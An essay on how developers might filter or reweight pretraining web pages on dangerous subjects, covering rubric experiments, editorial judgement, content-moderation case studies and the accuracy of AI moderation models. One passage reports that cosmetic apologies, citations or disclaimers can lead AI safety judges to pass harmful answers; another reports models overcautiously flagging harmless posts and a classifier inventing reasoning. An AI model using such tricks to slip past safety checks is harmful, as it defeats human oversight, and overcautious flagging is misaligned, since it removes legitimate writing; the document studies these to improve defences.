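| Version | Pages on dangerous subjects |
| --- | --- |
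| Unaltered | Stay as they are |
| Subject filter | All removed |
| Three-way filter | Toxic pages removed, Topical pages kept |
| Rubric | Weighted and masked by the rules above |
| Shuffled rubric | Masked in the same places, with the same weights assigned at random |

Every version should contain the same number of tokens and leave out the documents caught by the first rule. Researchers can test that rule separately with harmless substitutes, as O'Brien and colleagues did. When that group removed flagged documents in the last stage of training, they replaced them in one version with pages that the keyword check had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep the amount of science roughly steady. A similar replacement here would keep a loss of medical text from being mistaken for an effect of framing.

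The model needn't be very large. Li and colleagues at Meituan compared corpora by training models with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with the same architecture and settings. The model trained on the best corpus had an average benchmark score 1.8 percentage points higher than the next best. Framing might have a smaller effect than that, and the large changes that Tice and colleagues found came from text about AI itself. Researchers should therefore do at least two training runs for each version to see how much the results vary by chance.

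General benchmarks are the wrong measure because they can miss differences in safety. Maini and colleagues' models differed a good deal in safety, but averaged between 42.7 and 43.5 per cent on nine general benchmarks whichever version of the corpus they trained on. Tests of the base model are more promising because they are run before post-training, which can hide a difference. On prompts that invited a harmful continuation, their ordinary base model complied 44 per cent of the time and their safety-trained one 11 per cent.

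Mendu and colleagues built a test that bears more directly on framing. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, gave the opening of each to six base models and labelled what the models wrote next. The continuations were toxic about 76 per cent of the time after toxic openings and about 12 per cent of the time after Safe or Topical ones. If responsible writing teaches a model how to continue a responsible page, the rubric version should lower the 12 per cent figure. People would have to label a sample of the continuations, because labelling with Mendu and colleagues' own prompt would favour the corpus that the prompt had filtered.

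After giving each model the same post-training, the researchers should also measure how often it helps with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones and whether it can still identify which drugs are dangerous to combine. Clinicians could judge the models' replies to people in distress without knowing which model wrote each reply. A sixth version could keep the glorifying posts and attach a comment to each, because the experiment with 4chan posts leaves open whether a model needs some text of this kind.

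The comparison with the shuffled version matters most. Both corpora have the same subjects, masking and amount of repetition, and differ only in which pages get the high weights. If the rubric version does better than the shuffled one, framing caused the improvement. If the rubric version only matches the three-way filter, its seven fields are not worth the extra work. If the shuffled version does as well as the rubric version, developers could drop the framing fields and just stop deleting pages because of their subject.

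## Where editorial judgement resists codification

The seven-field rubric leaves many judgements to whoever applies it, such as whether a page "makes light of" a death. Editors make decisions like that every day, often using facts that are not in the text. Someone who scores billions of pages has to replace much of that judgement with instructions written in advance.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between a rule, whose content is fixed before anyone acts, and a standard, which gets much of its content afterwards, when a judge decides what it required in a particular case. WHO's advice to keep the suicide method out of headlines is a rule, but its advice to avoid describing the method "whenever possible" is a standard, because an editor still has to decide what is possible.

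Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually cost more to create, because their writers have to work out the answers beforehand. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for the official who later judges them. The choice between them therefore depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose a detailed rubric costs $100,000 more to write than a one-line instruction to remove irresponsible pages, but saves one cent of a rater's time on each page. It pays for itself after 10 million pages, a tiny fraction of a modern corpus. If people judged the pages instead, at a minute each, a billion pages would take more than 8,000 of them a year.

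This calculation leaves out mistakes. A rule catches some cases that its writers would have excused and misses others that they would have condemned. They can add exceptions, but the result is still a rule, because Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question from when the content is decided. The exceptions help only with cases that somebody foresaw.

Kaplow argues that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires. This advantage of rules mostly disappears with web text, because most web pages were written years ago by people who have never heard of the rubric. In future, writers who want their pages in a corpus may learn what raters reward, and some will add those features to pages that don't deserve a high score.

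### The "napalm girl" photograph

In 1972 a nine-year-old Vietnamese girl, Kim Phuc, ran naked and burned from a napalm attack on her village. The photograph of her, which the Associated Press credits to Nick Ut, won a Pulitzer Prize. In August 2016 the Norwegian author Tom Egeland posted it on Facebook among pictures that he said had changed the history of warfare. According to KQED, Facebook took it down and banned Egeland from posting for 24 hours. Other Norwegians then posted the picture in protest, and Fortune (2016) reported that Facebook removed many of those copies too and suspended some of the accounts.

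Facebook also emailed Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper, demanding that it remove the picture. The newspaper refused in a front-page editorial, and the free-expression group Index on Censorship supported it (*Facebook undermines media freedom by removing Vietnam War photo*, 2016). The prime minister, Erna Solberg, also posted the photograph. Facebook gave way on 9 September.

Facebook explained that it would normally presume a picture of a naked child broke its standards, and that in some countries such a picture might count as child pornography, but that it recognised the "history and global importance" of the "napalm girl" photo (Cremer, *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo*, 2016). *Facebook reverses move to censor 'napalm girl' photo* (Rediff, 2016) quotes its conclusion that "the value of permitting sharing outweighs the value of protecting the community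 by removal". Facebook apologised within days (The Jakarta Post, *Facebook apologizes for removing 'napalm girl' photo*, 2016). At the end of October a senior executive said that Facebook would allow more content that broke its standards, according to a later report in Fortune (2016).

The rule was sensible, because a moderator with a few seconds for each picture can't establish who a naked child is or whether she minds, and most such pictures should come down. Egeland's post contained some of the context that justified keeping this one, and a moderator who read the text with the picture could have used it. The rest, including the prize and the photograph's place in the history of the war, wasn't in the post, but Aftenposten's editors already knew it.

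An exception for famous photographs would have solved Facebook's immediate problem but not the general one. The picture was not yet famous when the first editors to see it had to decide whether to publish it. A moderator looking at a new photograph of a burned child from a current war is in the same position.

The correction also depended on complaints from a prime minister and a national newspaper. Facebook restored the copies of the picture that it knew it had removed. When a filter drops a page from a pretraining corpus, the page stays on the web, so its author never finds out and nobody complains.

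### Public interest

Editors sometimes publish a harmful detail because the public needs it, and that need often can't be judged from the text alone. An invented example is a sentence that tells readers when thieves come to Canal Street station and which door the only camera watches. If the manager has ignored three letters about the camera, printing the sentence may be the only way to get it moved. If nobody has told the manager, a decent editor would telephone first and wait before printing the same sentence.

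A developer can recover some of this from the page's address, date and publisher, which web archives usually keep. A local newspaper's report deserves more benefit of the doubt than an anonymous post with the same words. But the publisher is only a rough guide. Sky News Australia broadcast footage from inside the Christchurch mosque, while Erowid, which is not a conventional model for journalism, is careful about much of what it publishes. Source information should therefore help settle doubtful cases but never excuse a page by itself.

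The better reply is that the developer has an easier decision than the editor. The editor must decide whether the town should learn about the camera this week. A model doesn't need to learn about the blind spot at one station, so the developer can mask that detail and keep the rest of the story without knowing what the manager had been told. This works less well when the story depends on the detail. An investigation into a medicine that harmed people at its recommended dose makes little sense with the dose masked, and a model that advises patients should learn from it.

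### Fiction, satire and testimony

In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift recommends that the poor of Ireland sell their babies as food. He never steps out of character to say that he is attacking the people who let the poor starve. A rater that took the essay literally would give it a 0 for stance, and the formula would remove it. A capable model would probably recognise Swift's essay, just as Facebook eventually recognised the photograph, but it couldn't rely on fame to identify satire written last year by an unknown author.

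Novelists have similar reasons for letting a murderer narrate without correction. Testimony can also go without commentary, and a survivor who describes an assault in four flat sentences doesn't owe the reader a list of causes or a helpline. Facebook applied its rule to testimony too. The South China Morning Post reports that the company removed the photograph from Phuc's own page.

A genre field would help. For fiction, satire and testimony, the developer could ignore negative scores on the last four fields, so that a novel isn't penalised for leaving out context that a news report should supply. The stance field would need an instruction to judge the author rather than the narrator. The detail field should apply as before, because working instructions are just as useful to a reader when a character in a novel recites them.

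Raters also need worked examples, because an instruction like "judge the author rather than the narrator" is hard to apply. OpenAI uses such examples in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company usually pairs a good answer with a bad one on a hard request near a boundary, and keeps the number of examples small. Examples are useful only if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the examples in the latest version have obvious answers and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A rubric that used only Swift as its example of satire would have the same fault.

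Some evidence suggests that examples can largely replace written rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested both on posts from the social network Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* On 1,000 random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with the best selection of past decisions as examples. Using examples was about three times as expensive and slow, so a developer would do better to keep the written rubric and add examples where the rubric is weakest.

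*Case as Judge* (2026) extends the idea with a library of past decisions. The system retrieves cases similar to the new one and decides it by a vote among their labels. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library without changing the models. An editor who saved an unfamiliar satire from rejection could add it to the library as a precedent. This won't stop people who post propaganda and call it a joke, since they will choose whichever genre is treated most leniently.

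### Disclaimers and other surface signs

A page can carry the signs of responsible writing and still promote harm. The invented post about zellin nights includes a telephone number for advice, but offers it to "boring people". Real examples are usually less obvious. For instance, a page may sell a dangerous cure with a medical disclaimer at the top and twenty footnotes at the bottom.

Models that judge safety seem prone to this mistake. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that adding features that often accompany safe chatbot answers, including an apology, citations and an offer to help with something else, could change their verdicts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes other experiments in which small changes to harmful answers led judges to pass up to 100 per cent of them as harmless. These rates for chatbot answers probably don't carry over to web pages, which seldom begin by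 apologising for a refusal. But citations and disclaimers are common on the web, and the illustrative rubric rewards attribution.

A developer can test whether disclaimers affect a rater's stance scores by adding them to a few hundred pages that promote harm, removing them from a few hundred responsible pages, and scoring both sets before and after. If the stance scores change, the rater is responding to the disclaimer. Using several raters helps when they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may all give disclaimers too much weight, so at least one rater should be a person.

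Audits are the other safeguard, and they have to cover what the filter kept as well as what it removed. Majumdar and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, balanced across nine kinds of label, and judged about 16 per cent not unsafe. They also checked the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar in meaning to those, and judged 35 per cent unsafe. An audit of the labelled posts alone would have missed these unsafe posts. Neither figure is an error rate for the whole network, because neither sample has the network's ordinary mix of posts.

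### Norms that differ

In the same year as the dispute over the photograph, a Danish politician complained that Facebook had removed her picture of Copenhagen's Little Mermaid statue under its nudity rules, according to Artdaily's *Facebook backs off censoring 'napalm girl' photo* (2016). Most Danes would find that removal absurd. Political norms cause more trouble because each side may regard wording the other considers neutral as a lie, as the arguments over the BBC's use of "terrorist" showed.

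Some words change meaning with the speaker. Members of an insulted group sometimes reclaim a slur and use it among themselves as a joke or a term of affection, and a rater who doesn't know the speaker may see only abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) audits four widely used moderation models on this kind of language, comparing each with a general-purpose model to test whether specialised training helps. Majumdar and colleagues found that it can make performance worse. Meta's Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on random Bluesky posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap.

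Several raters from different backgrounds can expose such disagreements, but averaging their ratings hides them. Suppose seven of ten raters call a post abusive, and the three who call it harmless are the only ones who belong to the group in question. A majority vote would delete the post and discard the most useful information in the ratings. Recording the split and marking the post "uncertain" is better.

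The illustrative rubric handles this badly. Its middle score for stance, 0.5, covers both mixed pages and pages the rater can't interpret, and it halves the weight of both. A separate "uncertain" label for the second group would let the developer leave those pages at their natural frequency and count them. If raters marked a quarter of one community's pages uncertain but only 2 per cent of the rest, they would evidently need help with that community's language.

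Somebody still has to decide the cases that matter most. The BBC's editorial guidelines, for example, require programme-makers to consult a senior editor or specialist before making certain decisions, a procedure called mandatory referral. A developer could likewise have people review uncertain pages that would otherwise be removed. If a corpus has 100 million pages on dangerous subjects and raters are unsure about 1 per cent, reading those million pages at two minutes each would take 17 people about a year. A large company could afford that, but a university probably couldn't. It could instead group similar pages and have people decide one case from each group.

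Referring a hard page to a senior editor gets it the right kind of attention but doesn't remove the disagreement. Senior editors in Copenhagen and Riyadh may read the same page with equal care and reach opposite conclusions.

### Leaving it to the model

Perhaps a developer needs none of this machinery and could simply tell a capable model to keep responsible writing and leave the rest to its judgement. A good editor works from a short code and long experience, and current language models have been trained on the codes and on far more journalism than any editor has read. They also change Kaplow's calculation, because they make standards cheap to apply. Running Gemini 3.5 over Majumdar and colleagues' 4,000 test posts cost at most $49, or just over one cent each. At that price, a billion posts would cost about $12 million. Web pages are longer than posts, but only the minority on dangerous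 subjects need such careful reading.

The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, published on 29 October 2026, seems to support this argument. It reorganised the document around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and retired most of the detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

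The details give the argument less support. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style now adapts to what people prefer, but that firm safety boundaries and stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively, remain. OpenAI also added guidance on using context and on following social and professional norms. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority between instructions fundamentally the same. The change is roughly like a newspaper dropping its rules on commas but keeping its rules on naming children. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

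Even the line between style and substance is open to dispute. The retired material included instructions to love humanity and to be curious, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a style.

Some rules become unnecessary as models improve. OpenAI once had to tell its models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, and they now do so without instruction. In its March 2026 explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where there is a right answer, but can't by itself settle a trade-off between values. It adds that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people outside the company would have nothing specific to dispute. I think both points apply more strongly to scoring, because a chatbot's user can clarify an unclear request, while a model scoring satire has only the text as evidence of what the writer meant.

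The Bluesky experiment also suggests that detailed rules still help. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and descriptions of the labels, the models flagged far more random posts than people did. Adding detailed rules, including exceptions, roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25 per cent. Models with vague instructions were therefore overcautious, and the same fault makes subject filters delete responsible writing.

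Even the best result includes many errors. People judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and also flagged about 15 harmless posts. These numbers are rough because there were only 27 unsafe posts. Newer models may do better.

### Models that read a policy

A middle course is to write the policy down and give it to a model trained to apply whatever policy it receives. An ordinary classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that takes a policy and a text together, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and returns a decision. A developer who finds that the policy leads to wrong decisions about testimony can rewrite a paragraph of it and run the model again, without new labels or retraining.

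Its accuracy was modest. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy supplied. The larger version scored 46.3 per cent and the company's private equivalent 52.2 per cent. Such strict scoring gives low figures even for a fairly accurate model. A model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels could still do better, so a developer with a settled rubric and money for labels may prefer that older method.

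OpenAI uses its private tool selectively because reading a policy is slow. For subjects such as self-harm, a small, fast classifier first picks out the relevant text, erring towards catching too much, and the slower model then reviews it. Nvidia's newer model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), has both a quick mode for large volumes of text and a reasoning mode for audits, which cites the categories a text violates. Adding people as a last stage would complete the resemblance to a broadcaster's referral system.

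The written reasoning makes decisions easier to check, but auditors shouldn't rely on it entirely. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented material, including wording that doesn't match the policy the model was given. So an explanation that cites a rule on glorification may not show why the page failed.

### Whose judgement

Better models and clearer policies can reduce mistakes in applying a decision, but somebody has to make the decision. *Case as Judge* illustrates this with a test set of 50,000 posts, 10,000 of which get a different label when the policy changes. The posts stay the same, so even a skilled reader couldn't determine the right label from the posts alone.

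Two models can also apply the same policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues had models cite the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had labelled. When Google's Gemma 4 classified a post as rude and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 classified it as safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exceptions to it. Both interpretations may be reasonable. A developer who chooses one model as the rater also adopts its interpretation, probably without noticing.

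A policy-reading model is not neutral either. OpenAI trained its private tool by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements, so the tool learned to read a policy as those experts do. A company that uses its own model to select training text for the next one may pass on the preferences the first model learned.

Wikipedia's editors settle such questions by arguing openly with one another, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and asks the public where they disagree. Nobody has a comparable procedure for pretraining corpora. Model specifications have attracted far more attention, yet *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on how to write one and listed eight open problems.

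Decisions about a corpus are also harder to undo than decisions about a model's default behaviour. Users and developers can override many of the defaults in OpenAI's Model Spec, such as its neutral tone, but they can't change which pages a filter removed before training. Developers therefore have good reason to remove text only where people with very different politics would agree, as they largely do about instructions for mass-casualty weapons, and to keep writing from several sides of a contested subject.

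Publishing the rubric would let outsiders object to it, but they would also need to see which pages it removes. A public list of those pages would be an index to dangerous material on the web. A developer could instead show a random sample of them, in confidence, to suicide-prevention specialists, historians, people who use drugs and speakers of the languages concerned. The developer would still choose whom to invite and what to do when they disagree.
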